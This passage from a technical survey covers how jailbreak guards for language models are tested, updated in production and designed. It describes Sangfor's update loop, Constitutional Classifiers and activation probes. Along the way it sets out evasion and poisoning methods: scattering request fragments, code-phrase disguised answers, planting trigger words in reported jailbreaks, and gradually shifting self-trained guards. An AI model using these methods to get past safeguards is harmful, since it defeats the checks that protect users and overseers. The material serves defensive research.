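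Generating more variants of the same family adds little. If the correlation (r) between results within a family is 0.5, the family counts as at most two independent prompts (1/r), however many variants it contains. Spread over 100 families of ten, 1,000 variants would count as about 182 independent prompts. A tester with a limited budget should therefore look for more families before generating more variants of the ones they have.

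Real test sets can be just as concentrated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' collection come from 76 reusable texts paired with different harmful requests, an average of about 39 prompts per text. At a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 prompts would count as roughly 150 independent ones, or fewer because some texts appear much more often than others. The 0.5 is an assumption, and testers should estimate the correlation from their own results. They can also avoid the formula by resampling whole families instead of single prompts when they calculate the margin of error.

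Prompts can also be too similar in what they ask for. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) noticed that every prompt in one published family, which adds a meaningless string of characters to a template, made the same request. They built a replacement set with 850 different requests. One detector caught 11.4% of the original prompts on Llama 2 and 11.2% of the replacements, so the narrow set happened to give the right answer, though confirming this required the wider set.

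Correlation matters in a different way when an attacker tries repeatedly. The best-defended system in Peng and colleagues' tests let through about 1.3% of attacks. If every try were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.013)^100 ≈ 73%.

If the tries were fully correlated, so that they all succeed or all fail together, the figure would stay at 1.3%. Most systems are probably somewhere in between. For example, suppose the attack never succeeds on nine requests in ten, and each try on the rest has a 13% chance of success. The average is still 1.3% per try, but after 100 tries the attacker has answers to almost exactly 10% of the requests.

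A tester who tries each request only once can't tell these cases apart. They have to make repeated attempts and report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. These should include new variants as well as exact copies, because an attacker will use both.

### Comparing guards at the same refusal rate

One of the detectors Fomin compared caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Testers should therefore first choose what share of harmless prompts a detector may refuse, then set each detector's threshold to match that share, and only then compare how many attacks the detectors catch. The share has to be low, because at 5% a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them.

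The choice of harmless prompts affects the result as much as the choice of rate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four models from 2023 and 2024 and twelve attack families. They set each threshold so that the detector refused 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With those thresholds, one detector refused between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. Real users' prompts are less tidy than curated ones, and they tended to get higher scores.

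When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead, refusals returned to about 5% but detection fell. The results for that detector on Llama 2 were:

| How the testers set the threshold | Attacks caught, average of twelve families |
|---|---|
| 5% of curated prompts | 96.5% |
| 5% of real users' prompts | 57.0% |
| 1% of real users' prompts | 12.5% |

The detector's AUC was 0.935 throughout because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It averages over all possible refusal rates, including ones no service would accept. At the 1% setting, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on any model, although average AUCs reached 0.962.

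A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. On Llama 2, the same detector caught 11.4% of the family with meaningless strings when it refused 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of that family when it refused 7.6%. Results at a single threshold can therefore be misleadingly good or bad, so testers should report detection rates at several.

Harmless prompts that look like attacks need a separate test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes a test set of harmless prompts containing typical attack wording, to expose detectors that react to the wording alone. For a guard trained on jailbreak variants, the closest equivalent is a set of harmless requests disguised in the same way as the attacks. The guard's refusal rate on this set should be reported separately, because a few hundred such prompts would have little effect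 on an average over thousands of ordinary ones.

Unlike a detection rate, an F1 score depends on the proportion of attacks in the test. In Pendlebury and colleagues' time-ordered test, the same malware detector had an F1 of 0.45 when a tenth of the apps were malicious and 0.94 when nine-tenths were. Attacks make up half of many jailbreak benchmarks, far more than in ordinary traffic, so a guard's F1 score on them is higher than it would be in use.

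### Average and worst family

A defence's average score across jailbreak families measures how well it works if attackers use each family equally often. An attacker who can choose will use the family that works best, so the score on the family the defence handles worst is more informative about this kind of attacker.

A defence can do much better on average than on a particular family of attacks. Dang and colleagues' defence blocked an average of 68.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, but only 14% of those from one family, which hides the request in a routine writing or programming task. On Llama 3, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues studied most closely caught 74.2% of attacks on average, but only 0.2% of those from the family that uses meaningless strings. The AUC for that family was 0.918. Nearly all of its prompts scored above most harmless prompts but just below the detection threshold.

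Tehabsim and colleagues then gave the detector examples of the missed attack by replacing 200 of the 800 harmful prompts it compares against. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the targeted family also fell. Testing only the targeted family would miss the drop in the others, so results should list every family before and after the change.

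Chance alone can make the worst of several family scores look bad. Suppose a guard blocks exactly 90% of every family, and a test uses 20 independent prompts from each of ten families. At least one family will score 80% or less about 76% of the time. One of the twelve families in Tehabsim and colleagues' study has only 19 prompts. Testers should report the number of prompts next to the worst score, and retest that family with new prompts before drawing conclusions from the score.

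### Combining detection with attack success

A prompt that gets past the guard does no harm if the model refuses it, and a jailbreak that works on the model does no harm if the guard blocks it. For the system as a whole, testers need the share of attacks that do both. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, call this the evasion attack success rate and calculate it as

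ASR × (1 − detection rate),

where the ASR is the success rate on the model without the guard. If 60% of attacks work on the model and the guard detects 90%, the result is 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%.

The multiplication is valid only if the guard detects attacks that work on the model at the same rate as attacks that don't. Suppose half of all attacks are crude ones that never work on the model, and the guard catches all of them. The other half are subtle, and they all work on the model and get past the guard. The ASR and the detection rate are both 50%, so the formula gives an overall success rate of 25%, when the true rate is 50%.

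Multiplying the attack success rate by the monitor's miss rate can also overestimate how many attacks succeed undetected. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that examines a prompt only after the model has given an answer that looks harmful, so it skips failed attacks by design. It caught 81.5% of all attempts and 95.9% of the successful ones, which implies that about 85% of attempts succeeded. Multiplying 0.85 by the 18.5% of all attempts that the monitor missed gives 15.7%, but only 3.5% of attempts both succeeded and escaped detection.

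The correct formula uses the detection rate among successful attacks:

ASR × (1 − detection rate among successful attacks).

Testers who have the guard's and the model's results for each prompt can count the attacks that got past the guard and drew a harmful answer. If the two sets of results come from separate experiments, testers can multiply the overall rates instead, but this is riskier, especially if the experiments used different attacks or different versions of the model.

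### A checklist for a reported result

- Which of the four tests did the guard pass? If a report says only that the test prompts were "unseen", assume a random split.
- Did the testers separate families, or earlier attacks from later ones, before anyone generated variants? The data used for settings and thresholds should come from the training side.
- Did anyone look for overlap between the test set and public data that the guard may have trained on?
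- How many families are in the test, and how many different requests? A thousand variants of three jailbreaks are weak evidence about a fourth.
- What share of harmless prompts did the guard refuse, and did those prompts come from real users? Look for a separate figure for harmless prompts that resemble attacks.
- What is the detection rate at a refusal rate of 1% or less? An AUC or an F1 score can't replace it.
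- Which family had the lowest score, and how many prompts did it contain?
- How many tries did the attackers get for each request, and did they use fresh variants?
- Does the final success rate count attacks that both passed the guard and drew a harmful answer, or did someone multiply two averages?
- Could the attackers study the defence and change their methods? If they couldn't, the score applies only to attackers who don't adapt.

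## Updating a guard while the system is in use

A guard becomes less effective after release because attackers abandon the jailbreaks it blocks and try others. Piet and colleagues compared two detectors, each with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. The one they retrained every week caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the one they left unchanged caught 95.8%. A defender who retrains regularly needs a routine for finding new jailbreaks and releasing updates, and every update can also make the guard worse.

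### The update loop

| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a new jailbreak | The monitoring misses the same attacks as the guard | Outsiders report jailbreaks that set off no alert |
| Confirm it | A lucky one-off or a false report passes for a jailbreak | The prompt fails when staff repeat it with other requests |
| Generate variants | Variants lose the harmful request or the strategy | Staff who read a sample disagree with its labels |
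| Retrain | The guard learns the disguise instead of the harm | It blocks harmless requests in the same disguise |
| Check for regressions | The tests omit an old family or ordinary users' prompts | Old jailbreaks work again, or complaints about refusals rise |
| Release | The update comes late or misses some products | The jailbreak still works in live traffic after the fix |

Missed attacks are hard to detect automatically because the guard gives no alert for them. Piet and colleagues' monitor therefore starts from answers that look harmful. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt behind each answer from the request. The monitor then combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each seeking a different type of harm, and sends the combined prompts to a small model. If the small model's answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a universal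 jailbreak.

The monitor counts types of harm, so ten harmful answers of the same type count as one. It does this because a long prompt written for one purpose can make the model ignore a new request and answer the original one. As a result, the monitor overlooks narrow jailbreaks by design. It may also miss jailbreaks that work on the protected model but not on the small model. Because it wrongly flags about 1% of harmless prompts, Piet and colleagues suggest sending its reports to human analysts rather than using them to retrain the guard automatically.

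They also argue that missing a jailbreak's first use matters little, since a popular jailbreak will soon appear again. But this argument doesn't apply to a jailbreak that someone keeps private and uses once.

### When a quick response limits harm

According to Peng and colleagues, rapid response depends on early detection, quick fixes and low stakes for each failure. Early detection is more likely if the developer rewards people for reporting jailbreaks, and if most people who find them mean well and use similar strategies to those who don't. Quick fixes require agreed procedures and largely automatic testing and deployment. Low stakes give the developer time to fix the problem before much harm builds up.

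Suppose attackers get 100 harmful answers an hour from a jailbreak, and the developer notices it after 24 hours. If the fix takes another 90 hours, the attackers get 11,400 answers. If it takes 16 hours, they get 4,000. For spam or insults, the faster fix prevents about two-thirds of the harm. But if one answer contains the missing step for building a weapon, the damage may be done in the first hour, and a later update can't remove an answer the attacker has saved.

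One reply is that serious misuse may need more than one answer from the model. Peng and colleagues leave open whether an attacker would need many exchanges or only a few. If a weapons project takes months, and each question depends on the result of the last experiment, updating the guard within a day would cut the attacker off near the start.

This reply depends on how long the attacker's project takes, not on how many questions it involves. An attacker who can ask 200 questions in an afternoon will have all the answers before the fix arrives. The reply also fails if the attacker can find another jailbreak, which may only require modifying the old one.

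Peng and colleagues also raise the possibility that people will try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, before anyone uses it for something dangerous, which would give the developer a warning. But people with dangerous aims have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, as one Discord group in Shen and colleagues' collection did. Rapid response is therefore best suited to harms that accumulate over many answers.

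### A guard that updates in production

Sangfor has run the whole loop on live customer traffic since April 2026. The system that Ming and colleagues describe starts an update when it detects a new form of attack or a new kind of harmful content.

Staff find new forms of attack through customer reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Ming and colleagues consider these attacks too varied for reliable automatic detection. New kinds of harmful content are difficult for a different reason: their wording is ordinary and only the topic is new. For example, a bank might discover that its guard lets through requests for betting advice.

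To find such topics before customers do, the system calculates a novelty score for each conversation x from its embedding:

s(x) = average of 1 − cos(x, x′),

where the average covers the ten training examples x′ closest to x. It keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do when compared with one another, then groups similar ones together. Any group of at least 30 goes to staff, who decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what users discuss, or noise. A rare but serious threat may never produce a group of 30.

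Once staff confirm a threat, three agents, which are programs that use language models, take over. The generation agent writes the training examples, and the validation agent checks them and selects mainly those that the current guard finds hard. The routing agent trains a new guard and chooses what to do next from its F1 scores:

- If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data.
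- If the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, the new guard goes into use.
- In all other cases, the guard gets a round of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, and the agent tests it again.

A person takes over after two failures. A typical update takes 16 hours, including five for generation, three for validation and six for training. Reinforcement learning adds about eight hours, and two of the six updates below needed it.

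The table gives F1 scores for six of the 15 threats that Sangfor dealt with between April and June. The last column shows the best result among eight openly available guards that received no updates.

| Threat | Original guard | After its own update | After all six updates | Best fixed guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| False claims about who owns a territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 27.1 |
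| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 84.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 |

The improvement is large even for threats that other guards handled badly. Part of the improvement is due to Sangfor drawing the tests largely from traffic that its own guard had misjudged, which lowers the starting scores. The test for dangerous safety advice has only 184 examples, so a one-point difference there means little.

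To test the final guard on outside data, Ming and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that resemble the three jailbreaks in the table. The guard scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on them. The test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100.

Training the guard on one threat did little to prepare it for the next. After five updates, its score on mathematical notation, a sixth threat it had not yet trained on, had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7. Reinforcement learning in the fifth update raised the scores on all five threats the guard had trained on, but lowered the score on mathematical notation from 73.2 to 68.7. A regression test that covers only known threats can't detect that kind of loss.

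### Whether a guard passes on its blind spots

Sangfor's current guard helps select the training data for its successor, but it only judges how difficult each example is. The labels come from elsewhere, and a separate model checks them. If the guard confidently gives a correctly labelled attack the wrong rating, the system counts the example as hard and keeps it. When the labels are correct, the selection therefore retains attacks that the current guard fails to recognise, so they can be used to train its successor.

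Incorrect labels have the opposite effect. If the generator labels a harmless example as harmful and the guard rightly disagrees, the system counts this as a guard error and keeps the example. Suppose 80 of 4,000 examples (2%) have wrong labels, and the guard rates all 80 correctly. If the selection reduces the set to 2,235 examples, as it did for role-play, all 80 remain and their share rises to 3.6%. If the guard makes the same mistake as the label, the example looks easy and the wrong label goes unnoticed. This could happen when the model that checks the labels tends to make the same mistakes as the guard.

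Retraining a guard on its own labels is riskier. When an entirely new attack gets past the guard, it enters the training data as a harmless prompt, and retraining reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues had their detector label each week's prompts and then trained it on those labels. On their data, this worked as well as weekly training with human labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could recognise most new ones from their resemblance to old ones.

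### Three other ways to update

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard (September 2025) to update itself when a prompt looks unusual. It measures how far a prompt is from the average safe or unsafe prompt in its training data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)).

Here f(x) is the guard's internal representation of the prompt, μ is the average representation of safe or unsafe prompts, and Σ describes how the representations normally vary. The guard flags the prompt if both distances exceed a threshold taken from the training data. In a test with ten attack methods, it flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks. The reported precision implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts.

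The guard then learns from flagged prompts one at a time by low-rank adaptation. It needed a median of two updates, and therefore two examples, for a new attack. Its F1 score on old prompts varied by only about 0.4% during the updates. But Yang and colleagues reset the guard to the same starting point before each new attack, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of accumulating updates across attacks.

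They also trained one guard on all ten attacks in turn, without resetting it. The guard blocked every test prompt, but they apparently tested each attack just after training the guard on it, so the guard could have stopped blocking the first attack by the time it was trained on the tenth.

The updates in these experiments also used only genuine jailbreaks. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the guard would correctly flag about 950 of a million prompts and wrongly flag about 35,000. Someone would have to label the flagged prompts before the guard could safely learn from them.

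Looking for unusual inputs is also an unreliable way to detect harmful content written in plain language. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, it never reacted to the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, so it learned nothing about either. On the other four threats, it scored between 86.4 and 94.5 using all the examples that Sangfor's system had generated.

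DARWIN, Qi and colleagues' system, has a generator that keeps producing new attacks, so it doesn't wait for them to appear in live traffic. Each training round starts from the previous round's guard. The final guard's detection rate averaged 95.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for the guard it started from and 89.0% for the best of the other guards.

Qi and colleagues also tested it on attack families left out of training. The share of these attacks that got past the guard fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end. That 26% got through even though the attacks couldn't adapt to the guard. This kind of training can prepare a guard between incidents, but the defender still has to watch for kinds of attack that the generator didn't produce.

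*GuardrailAgent* (November 2026) describes a system that updates its stored knowledge without changing the model's weights. The system keeps separate collections of known jailbreaks, summaries of strategies from research papers, and examples of harmful answers. One agent uses the first two collections to check prompts, and another uses the third to check answers. When the second agent catches a harmful answer to a prompt that the first agent let through, the system adds that prompt to its collection of jailbreaks.

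The system started with nothing stored and learned only from this feedback. Its detection rate for prompts rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. It quickly learned to recognise attacks built on a fixed template, but did much worse when another language model rewrote each attack. A defender can correct a bad entry by deleting it, which is much simpler than retraining a guard.

The system learns only from failures that its second agent detects. In a test on jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, the first agent missed 13.7% and the second caught only 15.9% of those, so the system would have learned nothing from about five in six of the attacks the first agent missed.

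The method is also slow and expensive. Checking a prompt takes 6.8 seconds and costs about $0.006, so checking a million prompts a day would cost about $6,000 a day, not including checks on answers. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

### Forgetting and the build-up of false alarms

Training a guard on a new attack changes weights it also uses to recognise old ones, so it may forget what it learned earlier. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a guard's F1 score on old prompts was 80.0% after retraining all the weights and 85.2% after low-rank adaptation. With either method, the guard blocked nearly all the new attacks.

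Sangfor avoids most forgetting by training a fresh guard for each update, using all the data it has kept from earlier ones. If an update goes badly, the company can return to the previous guard. After all six updates, no earlier threat's score had fallen more than 0.6 points below its level just after the update that added it. The drawback is that the training set keeps growing. Each threat adds between 2,000 and 2,800 examples, so at 15 threats every two months, a year of updates would roughly double the 200,000 examples Sangfor started with.

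The release rule has a gap because it compares each guard only with the one before. The guard's score on an old threat could fall 5 points in each of five updates, 25 points in all, without breaking the rule. Nothing like this happened in the six updates, but a defender can easily prevent it by also comparing each new version's score with the best earlier score.

False alarms can build up in the same way. Suppose each update makes the guard refuse another 0.1% of harmless requests, and the errors are independent. After n updates, the added refusal rate is

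1 − (1 − 0.001)^n,

which is 1.5% after 15 updates and 8.6% after 90, about a year's worth at Sangfor's pace. A test with 2,000 harmless prompts would show only about two extra refusals per update, too few to distinguish from chance. Defenders should therefore compare each version with the original guard as well as with the last one, on the same large set of real users' prompts. Resetting the threshold after every update can keep refusals level, but the guard may then miss more attacks.

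The Sangfor results are somewhat reassuring. Between the original guard and the sixth update, F1 scores rose on five of six general benchmarks and fell from 77.0 to 76.8 on the other. That benchmark had dropped to 73.8 after the fourth update, so checking only the first and last versions would have missed the dip. False alarms can also rise while F1 stays steady if the guard misses fewer attacks.

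Qi and colleagues limit false alarms by training the guard mostly on harmless examples. Each round uses 500 examples, of which 450 are harmless, and half of the harmless ones are disguised. The final guard allowed 97.6% of the harmless requests in one test designed to provoke needless refusals, but only 80.0% in another.

### Planted reports

An attacker can also use the update loop to damage the guard, and the method differs between systems. Ming and colleagues did not test whether the staff who confirm each threat would recognise false reports. Even if staff recognise them all, an attacker could waste their time by sending groups of 30 or more strange but harmless messages.

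A guard that learns from its own labels has no such check. An attacker could start with prompts that the guard correctly rates harmless and gradually make them more like a jailbreak, so that each retraining moves the boundary a little. Piet and colleagues did not test this, because their experiments excluded adaptive attackers.

*GuardrailAgent* describes a system that searches the internet for jailbreak datasets, chooses among them partly by popularity, and adds their contents without human review. Someone could make the system block harmless users by publishing a dataset full of ordinary prompts and inflating its popularity.

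Staff can catch many false reports by trying the prompt on the protected model with several harmful requests. A prompt that never produces a harmful answer shouldn't enter the training data as a jailbreak. But this test doesn't catch a working jailbreak with something extra planted in it. In the bookshop, a rival could report a genuine catalogue-card jailbreak in which every card mentions the same popular author. The proliferation model might copy the name into a thousand variants, and the guard might then refuse any question about that author. Huang and colleagues' experiments with doctored jailbreaks show that corruption through the observed examples is a practical risk.

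Before generating variants, staff can look for words that are unusually common in the reported examples but irrelevant to the strategy. After training, they can add those words to harmless prompts and see whether refusals rise. It also helps to limit how many examples come from any one source and to record the source of each. If a report turns out to be false, staff can then remove everything generated from it and train a clean guard, which would take about six hours at Sangfor.

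## Blocking harmful content whatever the form of the attack

A defender who fits a guard to one jailbreak family at a time has to update it again whenever a new family appears. After five updates, Sangfor's guard was still poorly prepared for the sixth threat. The main alternative is a guard that recognises the harmful request or answer itself, so that rewording matters less. In the bookshop, such a guard would check the chatbot's replies and block any that reveal an ending, whether the customer had asked on a library catalogue card or a French data sheet.

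### The case for each approach

An attacker can disguise a request in many ways but still needs a usable answer. A guard trained to recognize forbidden answers can therefore block a new jailbreak the first time anyone tries it. Defenders can fit a guard to a family of jailbreaks only after they have seen at least one succeed, which is too late if a single answer can do serious harm. For the most dangerous topics, this is the best argument for training guards on harmful content rather than on known jailbreaks.

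But a content guard covers only harms that someone has defined in advance, while a guard built for a jailbreak family can block that family's jailbreaks regardless of topic. The form of a request also helps when its topic is ambiguous. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question, but a toxicologist will rarely encode it and tell the model never to refuse. And if a disguise hides the harmful content completely, a guard can detect only the disguise.

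### From written rules to a guard

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. They are named after their "constitution", a written list of what the guard should block and allow. In the published example, the forbidden topics are obtaining, producing and using chemical weapons. The permitted topics include household chemicals, school chemistry and cooking. They also include unrelated crimes, such as forging money, so that the guard learns to react only to chemical weapons.

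A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, changing the surrounding instructions and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. Unlike proliferation, which applies one disguise to many requests, this method starts with the requests and disguises them in many ways.

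The permitted list prevents needless refusals. Adding its examples to the training data also made the guard over 40% more robust, probably because a guard that scores harmless requests low can use a stricter threshold without blocking them.

One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Some harmful text can appear before the classifier stops the answer. This happened in 1.17% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts in one test.

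### What the first version achieved

Anthropic tested a prototype with people and a later system with automated attacks, so the best-known results don't all describe the same guard.

For the prototype, the company invited 405 people to seek a universal jailbreak, with rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why the paper reports "over 3,000" hours. A jailbreak had to draw answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

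Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which summarises both generations of the classifiers, mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty on the first generation. The January 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreaks, so the summary presumably refers to a later bug bounty.

Many jailbreaks did answer some of the ten questions. To show why partial success might matter less than it seems, Anthropic models a weapons project as a series of steps that must all succeed. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed one gives 50%. The most successful red-teamer, combining all their reports, got full detail on six questions of the ten. An attacker who gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest has an average chance per step of

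0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

If the project takes 50 steps, the chance of completing it is about 7.7% (0.95^50) with an unguarded model and about 0.0002% (0.77^50) with the guarded one. The real difference would be smaller, because people can repeat a failed step or ask a follow-up question. Anthropic offers this calculation only as an illustration.

The later system protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. These attempts used techniques absent from the training data, and some were designed to get past guards. The test was not strictly held out, because the researchers chose the guard's thresholds on their jailbreak dataset, apparently including these attempts. But they adjusted only two numbers this way, so it probably made little difference.

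The output classifiers caught a larger share of the held-out jailbreaks than of the familiar ones, which supports the argument for guarding content. A new disguise changes the input, but the harmful answer may look much the same as before. Anthropic also suspects that some of the new disguises made the model write worse, and therefore more suspicious, answers. Still, the classifiers generally improved as the developers added more kinds of transformation to the training data, so even a guard for content benefits from training on many forms of attack.

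The system required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. But it blocked an extra 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, and it wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a very difficult chemistry test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

### The January 2026 version

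Further testing showed that attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer. For example, a bookshop customer could agree with the chatbot that "the gardener caught a cold" means "the butler did it". A guard that checks only the chatbot's reply would then miss that the reply names the culprit.

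Anthropic therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Running it on all traffic took 50% more computation than the older design. To reduce this, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The smaller classifier can be set to flag exchanges far more readily than a classifier that refuses requests itself, because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

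The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe. The probe is a logistic regression, like the embedding classifier in RapidResponseBench, but its input at each token is the protected model's activations from all layers. The model already computes these to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Anthropic's example, it needs about 21,000 times less per token than even a small separate model.

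Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult because two conversations can begin identically before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Anthropic avoids this by giving most weight in training to the tokens to which the probe gives the highest harm scores. It also averages scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger an alarm.

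The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the system combines both scores to make the decision. The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

For each design, Anthropic counted "high-risk" jailbreaks, those that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half of an unguarded model's detail:

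| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team attempts | Cost relative to older design | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but there were too few high-risk jailbreaks to rank the newer designs by security. Even if the final design were no more secure than the oldest one, it would do this well about one time in seven. The three newer designs together allowed eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence that judging whole exchanges helps, though the campaigns also differed in their rewards and questions.

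The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the guard running in the background. The 2025 system's rate was 0.38%, but most of the drop can't be due to the new design, because the company's more recent copy of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%. The two systems also covered different topics.

### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. By January 2026, no single attack on it had produced answers to all eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't apply to malware, fraud or other topics.

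After about 30 hours of work, one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions. Six of eight is 75%, so this attack would have met FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak, although FAR.AI uses different questions and grades answers differently.

The bounty programme may also have missed attacks that more skilled people could find. No participant found a jailbreak that made the version with two classifiers answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort, which Anthropic mentions only in a footnote. Anthropic reports no such success against the final version, which is encouraging but isn't evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

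### Whether the training data includes known attacks

Constitutional Classifiers make some use of observed jailbreaks but don't depend on them. For the 2025 prototype, a model used descriptions of known techniques to write new attacks, which is close to proliferation. Anthropic left this data out of the later 2025 system because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden topics and confused the classifiers. Anthropic also warns that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommends checking that generated attacks work on a model without safety training.

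The 2026 classifiers probably learned from some real attacks. For one test, Anthropic used only conversations from red-teamers whose work it had never trained on, which implies that it had trained on the work of other red-teamers. The paper doesn't mention generating variants of successful attacks, and it lists automated red-teaming as a way to improve the data in future. Its results are therefore not evidence for or against proliferation.

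### Defences that need few attacks or none

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, tested how much a defence gains from training on jailbreaks at all. Their method leaves a model's weights unchanged and adjusts a fifth of its attention heads, the components that let the model relate each word to others in the text. While the model reads a prompt, the method multiplies the output of each selected head by

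α = exp(λ tanh(s)),

where s depends on what the head is responding to at that point and λ is the natural logarithm of 5. Because tanh(s) lies between −1 and 1, the method can weaken a head's output to a fifth or strengthen it up to five times. Training takes about a minute and needs only 15 harmful prompts, paired with refusals, and 15 harmless ones, paired with the model's usual answers.

They trained versions on different kinds of harmful prompt and tested them on five open models with nine types of attack:

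| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.44% | 98.52% |
| Plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak | 96.58% | 97.68% |
| Machine-optimised jailbreaks only | 97.18% | 97.96% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% |

The version trained on plain requests was almost as good as the version trained on three types of prompt. Training on human-written jailbreaks cut the share of attacks that got through from 3.56% to 1.68%, but doubled the share of ordinary requests that the model failed to answer. At least part of the gain may therefore come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

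The test favoured a defence trained on plain requests. The undefended models already rejected about 71% of the attacks on average. Six of the nine attack types add a machine-optimised string to a harmful request but leave the request readable, and none relies mainly on a cipher or a long conversation. When Obidov and colleagues let attackers adapt to the version trained on plain requests, it rejected 85.23% of attacks on average and 71.49% in the worst combination of model and attack.

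The detector that Zhang and colleagues presented in June 2026 uses 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts as reference points and doesn't train on jailbreaks. At each layer of the protected model, it ranks all 1,600 prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten closest harmless ones. That average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and at least 15.5 if ten harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one.

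The result is a sequence of numbers, one per layer, that traces the prompt's path through the model. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts throughout. A jailbreak often starts near the harmful ones and moves towards the harmless ones in later layers, which may be how it avoids a refusal. The detector has learned only what harmless paths look like, and it flags any path that differs too much from them.

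Across ten attacks on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the detector's average AUC was 0.94. Against one of these attacks on Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, partly because its reference points included 200 such prompts. Because it flags 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector would be more useful as a low-compute first screen than as the sole basis for refusing requests.

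Zhang and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of each detector. Against four earlier detectors that use a model's internal signals, an average of 60% of attacks on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna both worked and escaped detection. Against the new detector, 17% and 13% did. Some of this advantage may be temporary. Attackers can't optimise directly against a ranking, so in these tests they used an approximation, and a better one might succeed more often.

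### What remains for families

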